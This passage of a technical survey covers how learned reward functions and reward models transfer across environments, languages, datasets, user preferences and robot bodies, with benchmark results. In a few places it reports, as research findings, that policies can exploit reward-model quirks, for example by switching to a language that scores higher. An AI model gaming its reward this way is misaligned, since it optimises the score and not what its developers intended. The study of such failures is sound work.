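Expert demonstrations are often hard to collect, while changing the friction of an object or the layout of a simulated road is easy. Villin and colleagues therefore let the learner choose the environment for each demonstration from a fixed set. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert's degree of randomness is known.

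For each environment with dynamics $P$, the method computes an information matrix $H_P$, which measures how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to small changes in the weights. A change that has no effect on behaviour, such as shaping, contributes no information. If $H_k$ is the total information from the first $k$ demonstrations, the *information gain* of another demonstration under $P$ is

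$$g_k(P) = \big\lVert H_k^{-1/2}\, H_P\, H_k^{-1/2} \big\rVert$$

With a single unknown weight, $g_k(P)$ is the ratio of new to existing information. Villin and colleagues proved that the loss from using the current reward under $P$ is at most $g_k(P)$ times a measure of the remaining uncertainty. This bound is therefore weakest in the environment where a demonstration would be most informative.

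The method first warms up by cycling through all environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, which it needs to compute the information gain. It then repeatedly picks the environment with the largest estimated gain. After the warm-up, the largest loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. In an environment outside the set, an additional loss that more demonstrations can't remove can remain if behaviour there depends on aspects of the reward that no available environment reveals.

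The team tested the method on small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each learner 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments and measured its worst result across 1,000 new ones. The table gives the loss multiplied by 100, both for sets whose environments all differ to a similar degree and for sets in which some are nearly redundant and others unusual.

| Method | Similar degree of difference | Mixed |
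|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Taking each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying the expert's policy in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| GAIL's reward from one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |

Most of the gain in the first column comes from using several environments, while choosing them well matters more in the second. The single-environment results contradict the classical claim in its unqualified form. A reward learned by IRL under one set of dynamics transferred worse than a copied policy, even though the learner trained a new policy on that reward for every test environment.

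In a second experiment with 100 random mazes, active choice without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking each maze in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In these mazes the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were equally good. A failed or aimless demonstration can be informative if the learner knows that the expert had no better option.

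Villin and colleagues ran both experiments in small environments where they could compute optimal policies exactly. The mathematical guarantee applies only to the version with a warm-up, which performed slightly worse. They leave larger environments and neural-network rewards to future work.

### Solving for the reward and the new policy together

All these methods fit a reward first and then use it in a new environment. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this separation increases statistical error. They consider a developer who has expert demonstrations from a source environment and ordinary recordings from a target environment, which show its dynamics but not its rewards. To resolve the ambiguity in the reward, the researchers fix the reward of an anchor action $a_0$ in each state at a known value $g(s)$.

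The transfer then consists of three equations:

$$q_1 = u + \gamma_1 P_1 q_1, \qquad r(s,a) = q_1(s,a) - q_1(s,a_0) + g(s), \qquad q_2 = r + \gamma_2 P_2\,\Omega(q_2)$$

The first equation describes the source environment, where $u$ is the log-probability of the expert's action relative to a reference policy, minus $g$, and $P_1 q_1$ is the average of $q_1$ in the next state if the anchor action is taken there. The second equation turns $q_1$ into a reward. The third is the usual equation for a soft Q-function in the target environment, where $\Omega(q_2)$ is the value of acting well from the next state onward.

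The usual method solves the first equation approximately, freezes the reward and then solves the third, so any error from the first stage becomes an error in the target's reward. Hao and colleagues' *coupled minimax estimator* solves both equations as one problem. "Minimax" means that the estimator chooses functions $q_1$ and $q_2$ to minimise an objective, while choosing a second set of functions to find where the equations fail most.

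As an invented example with a single number, suppose the source equation is $q = 1 + 0.9q$, whose solution is 10, but fitting stops at 9.5. The usual method carries this 0.5 error forward. At 9.5, the two sides of the equation differ by 1 + 0.9 × 9.5 − 9.5 = 0.05, and dividing this by 1 − 0.9 gives the missing 0.5. Solving the equations together builds this correction into the target equation. In the full problem, the correction removes the *first-order* effect of the fitting error, which is the part proportional to the error. Only much smaller effects remain when the error is small.

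The correction can't compensate for errors in the estimated source and target dynamics, so these errors affect both routes equally. For example, if limited data give an estimate of 0.89 for a factor that is actually 0.9, the corrected answer is 9.1, which is still wrong. A developer could also reduce the fitting error by solving the source equation more accurately before freezing the reward. The joint method's advantage should therefore be greatest when an accurate solution is hard to get, for instance with large neural networks.

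#### The sepsis simulator

Hao and colleagues tested both routes in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations. Patients responded differently to treatment in the target environment, and giving no treatment served as the anchor action. The team used 25,000 recorded episodes from the target and between 2,500 and 12,500 expert episodes from the source. The joint method helped most with 2,500 expert episodes, the setting shown in the table. *Joint correction* is a variant that starts from the usual route's solution and adjusts it by solving both equations together.

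| Measure | Fit, then reuse | Joint | Joint correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the target's state values | 83.4 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Squared error in the reward | 5.6 | 4.8 | 18.6 |
| Regret of the target policy | 0.171 | 0.168 | 0.168 |

The joint method estimated the values of states far more accurately, but its policy was only about 2% better. When the target policy was more random, the joint method reduced regret by 1% to 4%. A policy depends on which treatment is best in each state, and the usual method apparently already ranked the treatments well despite its large errors in estimating value.

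The variant's policy was as good as the joint method's, but its reward had more than three times the error of the reward from the usual route (last column). Hao and colleagues trace this to errors about the no-treatment action, which enter every recovered reward because that action is the anchor. Good policy performance in the target environment therefore doesn't show that the reward is fit for reuse in another.

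Hao and colleagues don't claim that the joint method is better for every finite dataset, since it solves a larger problem and needs source data that cover the situations that matter in the target environment. It also needs data from the target before fitting begins, and its estimate is only for that target. Twenty hospitals with different patients would require twenty joint solutions, each with access to the original demonstrations, whereas a developer could reuse one frozen reward at all twenty, including any not considered when fitting it.

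## Transfer to new subjects, languages and preferences

Text generation has fixed dynamics, so a language reward model never has to cope with anything like the ant's disabled legs. Reuse can still fail because the texts are different or because people want something else. Four kinds of shift are common, and each breaks a different assumption:

- **New subjects** change the prompts. Reuse assumes that the features that marked good answers in the training data, such as a friendly tone in chat, also mark them in the new subject.
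- **A new language** changes the words of prompts and responses. Reuse assumes that the model represents the same meaning similarly in both languages, and that a good answer is still good after translation.
- **A different policy** changes the responses. Reuse assumes that the reward model can judge styles and mistakes that its training comparisons may not contain.
- **People with different preferences** change which answer is better. Reuse assumes that they agree with the original annotators.

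More varied training data can help with a new subject, language or policy, because the correct scores don't change. But when people disagree, no single score for a prompt and response is right for everyone. Suppose 60% of users prefer a short answer and 40% prefer a long one. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all their choices scores the short answer log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher, and a reranker using it gives everyone the short answer. The model can do better only if its input includes information about the user.

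### Rewards from another language

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) were the first to test reward reuse across languages, in *Reuse Your Rewards*. They trained reward models on human ratings of summaries in six languages, and on human comparisons of chatbot replies in English, Spanish and Russian. They used each reward model in all the languages of its task, either to choose the best of 64 responses or to provide the reward for RL. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred the reranked summary to an ordinary one from the same policy, so 50% means no improvement.

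| Language of the summaries | Reward from the same language | English reward | Worst reward from another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3% | 56.4% | 46.5% |
| English | 55.5% | 55.5% | 46.5% |
| Spanish | 62.4% | 66.1% | 59.2% |
| Russian | 63.6% | 70.7% | 65.6% |
| Turkish | 60.4% | 67.2% | 59.0% |
| Vietnamese | 58.0% | 63.1% | 56.3% |

In all five other languages, the English reward did better than the language's own reward. On average, rewards from another language did about as well as rewards from the same language (58.8% and 58.7%). Only 4 of the 30 cross-language combinations fell below 50%, and all 4 applied the Russian or Vietnamese reward to German or English summaries.

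People also judged English and Spanish responses, and they preferred the optimised ones in every cross-language combination they saw, with win rates from 52% to 71%. They judged only 100 prompts per combination for reranking and 250 for RL, so most differences between reward languages could be due to chance. For chatbot replies, RL had little effect even when the languages matched.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit quirks in a reward model of its own language, such as higher scores for certain words, but rarely uses those words in another language. Their direct evidence is weak, since word counts explained 65% of the variation in scores when a reward model scored text in its own language and 63% when it scored text in another. The English reward model also had the most labelled data in both tasks, which may explain part of its success. But the Vietnamese reward model did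 better than the Russian one on Russian summaries, even though the two had about the same number of ratings.

A developer cannot easily predict which language's reward model will work. Ranking the languages by their reward models' accuracy on labelled data hardly agreed with ranking them by win rate. The win rate also depends on how the reward model is used. On German summaries, the Vietnamese reward model had a win rate of 46.5% in reranking but 63.9% in RL.

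Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, gave each language the same amount of training data by translating 86,000 English comparisons into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They used two base models, each with 3 billion parameters. In each of the four languages, the reward models trained on English were on average 2.6 to 6.0 points more accurate than those trained on the translation. On Chinese chat, however, the English-trained models were 11 to 14 points less accurate.

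The English-trained models had their largest advantage, 12 to 27 points, on reasoning in Korean and Chinese. Machine translation may have damaged the maths and code in the translated training data, so the comparison may favour English. Hong and colleagues offer another explanation, that training on English changes the base model's internal representations least and so preserves more of what it had learned about other languages.

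The team also used the English-trained rewards to label answers from another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then trained that model on the labels with DPO. This raised its win rate against GPT-4-Turbo by up to 9.3 points. The English-trained rewards did at least as well as the local ones in all four languages.

However, an English reward model can beat the target-language alternative and still be much less accurate than it is in English. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, was 90.4% accurate in English, 80.1% in Spanish and 69.6% in Chinese. A year later, *mR3* (2025) still described reward models as weaker outside English. *CroCo* (2026) reports that a newer Skywork model outperforms the older ones on a test in 23 other languages.

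### Scores that shift with the language

These accuracy figures measure only whether a model correctly orders two answers in the same language. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) compared the scores themselves across languages, giving four reward models and four prompted judges the same prompts and responses in English and in professional translations into 22 other languages. Responses in languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of web pages was −0.81.

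In one safety test, a Skywork reward model ordered 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly. But with one cut-off for all languages, 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones passed. For example, one prompt asked why free speech leads to hate speech, and the worse answer accepted this premise. It scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, so it passed only in Ukrainian. Two newer prompted judges showed the same pattern, with gaps of 14 to 33 percentage points between the languages with the highest and lowest pass rates.

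The shift acts much like the constant $C(x)$ in pairwise training. It is harmless in reranking and in comparing two policies on the same prompts, unless a policy can change the language of its response. Zhou and colleagues warn that RL could then teach a policy to switch to a language that the reward model gives higher scores, though they did not train any policies. A separate cut-off for each language would correct the average shift if the system identifies the language correctly.

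The cause is only partly clear. The models gave higher scores to text that was harder for them to predict, but language still affected the scores after the team controlled for predictability.

### New datasets with the same aim

The critics learned by R-AIRL still improved reranking on new subjects, but Razin and colleagues found that both explicit and implicit reward models performed close to chance on a new maths dataset.

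A reward model can lose accuracy even on a new dataset with the same aim as its training data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one of three helpfulness datasets or one of three harmlessness datasets, then tested them on the other two with the same aim. The datasets differ in many ways at once, including labelling rules and response length. Preferred responses average 56 tokens in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3.

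The team studied *weak-to-strong* training, in which a small model supervises a larger one. This imitates a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. A small teacher model learned from the correct labels for half of a dataset, then labelled the other half. A student model with 8 billion parameters learned from the teacher's labels. The table shows the accuracy of Llama models trained on HelpSteer3.

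| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student with ANCHOR | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Large model, correct HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

Some gains disappeared on new data. A Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless beat its teacher by 3.1 points on that dataset but only matched it on a new one, RAIL. However, averaged over both model families and all datasets, students without ANCHOR beat their teachers by more on new datasets (2.4 points) than on familiar ones (1.2 points), so the paper's title overstates the problem.

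The loss of absolute accuracy is more serious. Students scored 1.0 point lower on familiar datasets, and 6.4 points lower on new ones, than a large model trained on correct labels from the test dataset. Even if the students had learned from correct labels in their original dataset, they would still fall 5.2 points short on new datasets, so most of that loss comes from the change of dataset.

Le and colleagues suspect that training pulls a model's representations towards features of one dataset. Their method, Representation Anchoring (ANCHOR), penalises this movement:

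$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{Td}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - h_t^{0}\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual preference loss, $h_t$ is the student's final-layer representation of response token $t$, and $h_t^0$ is the representation of the same token in a frozen copy of the original model. $T$ is the number of response tokens and $d$ the length of each representation. The penalty applies to both responses in a pair. The frozen copy adds about 14% to training time, and the developer can discard it afterwards.

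ANCHOR reduced the average shortfall on new datasets from 6.4 to 5.5 points. It also removed the 1.0-point shortfall on familiar datasets, an improvement of about the same size. The results in the table are probably the most favorable to ANCHOR, because the team chose $\lambda$ using Llama and HelpSteer3. With Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR lowered accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 59.4% to 56.8%.

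The Llama students also had to choose the best of four answers to UltraFeedback prompts. Students trained on HelpSteer3 chose correctly 45.2% of the time without ANCHOR and 48.9% with it. For students trained on Anthropic Helpful, the figures were 44.2% and 45.2%. Students trained on UltraFeedback reached 53.6% and 55.5%, so training on that dataset raised accuracy more than adding ANCHOR did.

### Preferences stated in the prompt

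*RMGAP* tests whether a reward model changes its standard to suit the prompt. The benchmark has 1,097 sets of four answers to the same question, which language models wrote in different styles. Each answer has a prompt, phrased in three ways, for which it is the best of the four. In a set about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise definition for legal documents, and another for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

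Across 24 reward models and prompted judges, the highest scores were 70.0% for ranking pairs correctly and 49.3% for picking the best of four answers. A reward model that ignored the prompt and always ranked the four answers in the same order would score 50% and 25%. Within the Tulu 3 family, the explicit reward model scored 7 points higher on pairs than the DPO model's implicit reward.

Rephrasing a prompt often changed the ranking of the answers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which got the most pairs right, put all four answers in the same order under all three phrasings only 58% of the time. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, was almost as accurate when prompted to rank the answers in a list, but its order stayed the same only 16% of the time.

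Consistency alone does not show that a model is good, since one that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent. The two DPO rewards in the test were about as consistent as the Skywork model (56% and 59%) but got only 54% to 55% of pairs right.

The prompts in *RMGAP* make clear what the user wants, so one reward model could in principle judge every case correctly. The benchmark therefore does not test what happens when two people send the same prompt but want different answers. All its text is in English, and language models wrote the answers and the tailored prompts.

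### Reranking for individual users

In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) tested reranking for individual users. A 7-billion-parameter policy wrote up to 64 candidates for each prompt, and the prompt included some of the user's history or a summary of it. Four general reward models each chose a candidate. The team scored each chosen candidate by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference text for that user on a scale from 0 to 1. In the short-form tasks, the reference was the headline, paper title or tweet that the user had written.

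Sampling more candidates mostly did not help on these short texts. For news headlines, scores with all four reward models stayed within 0.005 of the single-sample score. For paper titles and tweets, scores mostly fell as N grew from 1 to 64, by up to 0.038 for titles and 0.025 for tweets, both with the InternLM2 reward model. URM was the only reward model that improved scores on any of the short-form datasets, by at most 0.009.

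On three datasets of long answers, none of the reward models ended above its single-sample result. The exception was explanations of recommendations, where results improved by up to 0.025 on Amazon products. Better candidates were available throughout, as choosing by word overlap itself gave steadily better results up to N = 64. The best reward model achieved at most 23% of this possible gain on any dataset.

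The team instead trained a small network, with 2.8 million parameters, on candidates labelled by word overlap. Its inputs are the policy's internal representations of the prompt, the user's history and the candidate. At N = 64 it beat the general reward models on all nine datasets. Fine-tuning one of the 8-billion-parameter reward models on the same kind of labels worked even better, so general reward models can learn the task but need new training for each dataset. The small network would probably need retraining for each new policy, because it depends on that policy's representations.

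Differences in personal taste may not be the main reason the general models failed. On the recommendation datasets, giving the trained rerankers another user's information changed the word overlap by at most 0.0008. The rerankers had probably learned what reference texts in each dataset usually look like, while the policy had already used the personal details when writing the candidates.

Word overlap is also a narrow measure, since a good headline scores poorly if its wording differs from the reference. Reranking helped in the Personalized RewardBench tests, so the flat results here may be partly due to the measure.

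### What carries over

A reward model's ranking of answers to the same prompt transfers best. A developer can reasonably try an English reward model for reranking in another widely used language after checking it on some labelled examples. Absolute scores do not transfer reliably, so any cut-off needs to be reset for the new language. A reward model can serve people with different preferences only if the prompt shows what they want. Even then, current models often either fail to follow those preferences or change their ranking when the wording changes.

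Most of these findings come from experiments on only a few models. Wu and colleagues used one base model for each task, Hong and colleagues used two small models, and Le and colleagues used two model families and six datasets. Ma and colleagues used one policy and trained each reranker once. The evidence is weakest for languages with little written text, where annotators are hard to find and reusing an English reward model would save the most work. Wu and colleagues studied only languages with plenty of text. They also expect transfer to be worse for tasks where the best answer depends on local culture.

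## Transfer across robot bodies

A reward model may have to score a robot that was not in its training data, because laboratories replace their robot arms and many recordings of everyday tasks show human hands. Even when the task stays the same, the robot's body, or *embodiment*, determines which actions it can take, how they look on camera and how long they last.

In *transfer out of one body*, a developer learns a reward from one robot and applies it to another. A developer can also learn the reward from many robots and reuse it on a new one. Training on many robots makes reuse easier because the new robot may resemble several of the old ones, so success in this case doesn't show that a reward learned from a single robot would transfer.

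### Joint angles, actions and video

A Franka arm has seven joints and a UR5e has six, so a reward function that takes seven joint angles can't accept the state of a UR5e. Even when two arms have the same number of joints, the same angles can put their grippers in different places. Rewards over actions have a similar problem, since the same motor command can move two robots differently. Restricting rewards to states, as AIRL does, doesn't make them transfer, because the states also differ between robots.

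A video shows both the arrangement of the objects, $o$, and the robot's body, $b$. For many tasks, the true reward is a function $g(o)$ of the objects alone, since whether a towel is folded, for example, does not depend on which robot folded it. A reward model that learns to ignore $b$ can therefore judge these tasks for any body.

Demonstrations by one robot don't force a model to do this. If the arm always returns to the same resting position after folding the towel, the arm's position predicts success as well as the towel's state does. Adding a robot that rests somewhere else breaks this correlation, much as demonstrations under several dynamics rule out rewards that fit only one of them.

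Video also does not directly show contact forces or whether a grasp is stable, so a reward model that relies on it may miss a failure until the object visibly slips, as Liang and colleagues note in the Robometer paper. A reward computed only from the objects cannot describe a goal that concerns the body itself, such as waving or dancing.

### XIRL: matching videos of different bodies

Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, learned rewards from videos of different bodies doing the same task. Their method matches a frame of one video to another video and back again:

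1. A network converts each frame into an *embedding*, a short list of numbers. Call the embeddings of one video $u_1,\dots,u_m$ and those of the other $v_1,\dots,v_n$.
2. For frame $i$ of the first video, average the embeddings of the second, giving more weight to closer ones: $\tilde v = \sum_k \alpha_k v_k$, with $\alpha_k \propto e^{-\lVert u_i - v_k\rVert^2}$.
3. Match $\tilde v$ back to the first video with weights $\beta_j \propto e^{-\lVert \tilde v - u_j\rVert^2}$. The predicted frame number is $\sum_j \beta_j\, j$.
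4. Adjust the network to bring this number closer to $i$.

The embeddings come to represent task progress because it changes in the same order in both videos. Recognising the body doesn't help much, since the body stays the same throughout each video. A network that gave all frames the same embedding would do badly, because step 3 would always return the middle of the video. The reward is the negative distance between the current frame's embedding and the average embedding of the demonstrations' final frames.

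In the main simulated test, an agent had to sweep three pieces of debris into a goal zone. Its body was either a gripper or a short, medium or long stick. The long stick can sweep up everything at once, while smaller bodies need several trips, so the same moment in two videos can show very different amounts of progress. Rewards learned from videos of some of the bodies were used to train policies for a body that was absent from the videos. The rewards worked for new bodies as well as familiar ones. In another test, videos of people provided the reward for a simulated robot, which learned with less practice than it needed with the best earlier methods.

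XIRL showed that a reward learned from only a few bodies can transfer to a new one. However, it learns only from successful demonstrations and needs new ones for every task.

### Robometer: one reward for many tasks and bodies

Robometer takes a written instruction, so it can evaluate tasks it has no demonstrations of. Its million training trajectories come from 21 robot platforms and include human videos, simulations and failed attempts. Some of the human videos are paired with robot trajectories of the same task, which should help the model evaluate a task regardless of which body performs it.

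The model builds on Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. In training, it processes an instruction and two videos as follows:

1. Take eight frames from each video, so that length doesn't indicate which attempt is better.
2. Insert a marker after every frame of the first video. The model computes a hidden representation of the marker using only the instruction and the frames so far.
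3. A small network, the *progress head*, converts this representation into probabilities for ten levels of progress between 0 and 1. Their average is the progress score.
4. The *success head* uses the same representation to estimate the probability that the task is complete.
5. Insert one more marker after both videos. The *preference head* uses it to predict which video better completes the instruction.

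Training minimises the sum of the three heads' losses. In successful demonstrations, the progress target rises evenly to 1, and the success target is 1 only at the end. The pairs for the preference head come from three sources:

- **Different outcomes.** A demonstration and a failed attempt at the same task form a pair.
- **Different tasks.** The instruction matches only one of the two videos, and the progress target for the other is 0 throughout.
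- **Rewound videos.** The model compares a normal clip with one that runs partly or wholly backwards, whose progress targets fall as the robot appears to undo its work.

#### Six bodies, three of them new

On the team's 976 test recordings, Robometer reached a rank agreement of 0.64 with the true order of attempts, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward-4B and 0.47 for RoboReward-8B. The recordings show six bodies, including human hands, and three of the six are absent from the training data.

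About 0.09 of Robometer's lead over RoboReward-4B in rank agreement comes from its larger dataset and 0.05 from its method, since Robometer still scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data. Broad data alone was not enough. ReWiND, a reward model that uses a small network, scored only 0.01 after training on the same million trajectories as Robometer. In a separate ablation, replacing Robometer's pretrained vision-language model with a larger version of ReWiND's network also destroyed its accuracy on new tasks.

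The 0.64 averages over familiar and unfamiliar bodies, so it shows that the ranking remains useful on a mixture of the two, but not how much worse the ranking gets on unfamiliar bodies.

A developer who has labelled data for the new setting can also fine-tune the model. On RoboFAC, a dataset of simulated and real failures and corrections, Robometer's rank agreement rose from 0.44 to 0.80 with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the original Qwen3-VL in the same way gave only 0.10. A general reward model can therefore be worth reusing even if it isn't accurate enough before fine-tuning.

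#### RoboReward

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with a simpler output, a grade from 1 to 5 for the video of a whole attempt. Most public recordings show successes, so the team generated failures from them by pairing the same video with a different instruction, for example one that the robot nearly fulfilled, or by cutting the video short and giving it a lower grade. The resulting training set has 45,000 graded attempts.

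Simulations guided the choice of grades. On three manipulation tasks, policies trained much faster with a learned progress score than with a learned success-or-failure judgement. Five grades worked about as well as a continuous score and are easier for people to assign consistently.

The RoboReward paper tested 22 models on 2,831 attempts by 14 kinds of robot body, with labels that people had checked. The two versions of RoboReward came first and fourth, ahead of much larger general-purpose models. In RL on a real robot, rewards from the 8-billion-parameter version led to more successes than rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model for robotics, but human rewards worked better than either.

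#### Four uses on three robots

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer's uses on three robots, only one of which was in its training data.

| Use | Robot | Robot in Robometer's training data? | Result with Robometer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online RL, one stage | Franka | Yes | Success rises from 20% to 85% | 55% with RoboReward |
| Online RL, two stages | Franka | Yes | Success rises from 20% to 70% | 20% with RoboReward |
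| Offline RL | SO-101 | No | Average success 2.4 times the best alternative | RoboReward or success-only reward |
| Data retrieval | Two-armed Trossen | No | Average success 4.5 times the best alternative | RoboReward and two retrieval methods |
| Failure detection | Franka | Yes, in other scenes | Average F1 of 0.81 | 0.74 with RoboReward |

The online RL experiment trained an existing policy further on the real robot, using Robometer to provide the reward and determine when to end each attempt. A person only had to reset the scene. For the two-stage task, a language model split the instruction into stages, and Robometer's success score determined when to move on. This is strong evidence that Robometer can be reused with a new policy, but it doesn't test transfer to a new body, because the Franka was already familiar to Robometer.

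In **offline RL**, a policy learns from recordings without further practice. The team mixed expert and clumsy demonstrations of two tasks on the SO-101, a small arm that Robometer had never seen, and tried several discount factors for each reward. Robometer worked best with the lowest, 0.9, which makes the policy give more weight to near-term rewards. This makes sense only if the reward indicates progress along the way. RoboReward did about as well as a reward given only for success, because its five grades provide little guidance between steps and it often gave clumsy attempts high grades.

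For data retrieval, either the preference head or the progress score can be used to find clips relevant to an instruction, and both worked on the unfamiliar Trossen robot. The two tests on new robot bodies therefore support reusing the reward model after broad training, although each policy result is based on only 20 trials.

### Detecting and locating failures

Robometer detects a failure when its progress score is inconsistent, for instance when it drops sharply or stops rising. Half of the 70 failures in the test were irreversible, such as spills, and half were attempts that stalled or ended too early. GPT-5-mini had an average F1 of 0.33 on the same attempts.

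The team also tested a monitor that warns of failures based on the acting policy's uncertainty about its next action, and the monitor had an F1 of 0.48. Monitors with access to a policy's internal state can sometimes predict a failure before it becomes visible, but a developer has to refit them for every policy, whereas an external reward model can monitor any policy.

It is easier to tell that an attempt failed than to tell when it went wrong. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 35 two-armed tasks, used the start of a model's largest drop in score to estimate when the failure began. For Robometer, the average error was 30% of the attempt's length, or about 18 seconds in a one-minute attempt. The error rose to 35% on different robots.

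Models are also unreliable at detecting whether a correction worked. When a robot's attempted repair failed, Robometer's score fell at the end of the attempt in only 45% of cases. An automatic monitor could therefore treat an attempted repair as a successful one and let the robot continue. However, Robometer may already be useful for deciding whether to call a person after a failed attempt.

### Replacing an ARX robot with a UR5e

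Measuring the effect of changing the robot's body requires keeping the task and scene the same. Liu and colleagues did this in simulation by replacing a two-armed ARX robot with a pair of UR5e arms. Human operators controlled both robots and recorded attempts at the same tasks.

The team used three tests of whether a model's scores follow progress, each on successful attempts:

- **Forward order** is the rank correlation between the scores and time.
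- **Reversal** plays the recording forwards and then backwards without a break. It averages the model's agreement with rising progress in one half and falling progress in the other.
- **Memory** measures forward order in tasks where the robot returns to similar-looking states, so that a single frame doesn't show how much it has done.

The table gives simulation results only, multiplied by 100. Forward order and reversal are averages over 13 tasks, and memory is an average over two. Flora is a reward model trained on graded partial outcomes. ProcVLM is a 2-billion-parameter model that writes down the remaining steps before it estimates progress.

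| Model | Forward order: ARX | UR5e | Reversal: ARX | UR5e | Memory: ARX | UR5e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 92.7 | 92.4 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 87.5 | 73.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, prompted | 98.2 | 98.5 | 95.3 | 96.2 | 93.4 | 83.7 |
| Robometer | 81.9 | 83.5 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| RoboReward-4B | 82.4 | 81.1 | 43.8 | 43.3 | 82.2 | 79.6 |
| ProcVLM, no demonstration | 56.2 | 56.8 | 51.2 | 47.9 | 16.0 | 19.6 |
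| ProcVLM, one ARX demonstration per task | 87.5 | 85.3 | 87.3 | 84.7 | 32.8 | 33.5 |

Replacing the robot hardly affected forward order or reversal. The small increases may reflect easier UR5e recordings rather than better judgment of that robot. Flora and GPT-6.1 Sol lost 14 and 10 points on memory, which suggests that keeping track of completed steps transfers less well, though the evidence is weak because it comes from only two tasks.

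Liu and colleagues call the ARX results "in-domain", but that label means little for a model that wasn't given their ARX demonstrations. For such models, the comparison shows that a broadly trained reward model works about equally well on two robot bodies.

The last two rows of the table come closer to testing transfer from one robot to another. Fine-tuning ProcVLM on one ARX demonstration per task raised forward order by 31 points on the ARX and 29 on the UR5e, and reversal by 36 and 37 points respectively. What ProcVLM learned from the ARX therefore transferred almost completely to the UR5e. However, it had already trained on other robots, so this doesn't show that a reward learned from the ARX alone would transfer.

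Less of the improvement carried over when the exact instruction mattered. In one test, the reward model had to assign a successful attempt more progress under the correct instruction than under four altered ones, which changed the object, action, placement or another requirement. The demonstrations raised ProcVLM's result by 37 points on the original robots and by 28 on the new ones. These figures also include the real-world half of the benchmark, where an ARX replaced a different robot.

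The models also distinguished success from failure about as well on new robots as on the original ones. Across both halves, Robometer gave the successful attempt the higher final score in 81% of pairs on the original robots and 85% on the new ones. Flora did so in 90% and 92%. RoboReward-4B did so in only 28% and 25%, but this test counts ties as errors, and a model with five grades often produces ties.

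### A perfect score from a clock

In the table, RoboReward's scores follow progress well in forward order but poorly in reversal. Both results are possible because a model can do well in forward order without using the video. The forward-order measure, *value-order correlation* (VOC), compares the score $v_t$ at each moment of a successful video with the time $t$. A model that ignores the video and returns the share of time that has passed, $v_t = t/T$, where $T$ is the video's length, therefore gets a perfect VOC of 1.

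The clock fails when progress doesn't increase with time. In the reversal test, its score keeps rising during the backward half, so it gets +1 for the forward half and −1 for the backward half, which average to 0. It also can't rank attempts, because every attempt ends with a score of 1. However, the clock would get a perfect score on the memory test, so RoboReward's 82 on that test doesn't show that RoboReward retains information about completed steps.

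Robometer does well on the reversal test, but it trained on rewound videos, which are very similar to the test. Real setbacks, such as a robot dropping a cup, do not look like reversed video, so the test may overstate how well Robometer recognises them.

### RRM-Bench-1K: good judges of results, poor judges of progress

In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, Guoqiang Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this on setbacks that occurred naturally. Their benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, contains 1,117 videos of policies controlling five kinds of real robot. Annotators marked when each required condition became true or stopped being true, so the correct score falls if the robot knocks over something it has already put in place.

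The team looked for videos with misleading signs of success, such as a robot wiping a table with an empty gripper, putting an object in the wrong place, or completing a step and then undoing it. Random samples contain few such cases. The study compared 27 *evaluators*, meaning trained reward models and prompted general-purpose models.

In the table, a detected fall is a one-second step in which both the correct score and the model's score fell. The third results column gives the share of true falls that the model detected, and the last gives the share of its predicted falls that were true.

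| Evaluator | VOC | Rank agreement on final results | True falls detected | Predicted falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |
| Flora | 0.92 | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 0.26 | 27% | 28% |
| Elapsed time only | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | None predicted |

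The best evaluators are useful for judging whole attempts. The final scores of GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora identified the most complete attempt at a task at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half the time for a random choice. The tenth of attempts that Robometer or RoboReward scored highest contained about twice as many full successes as a random tenth.

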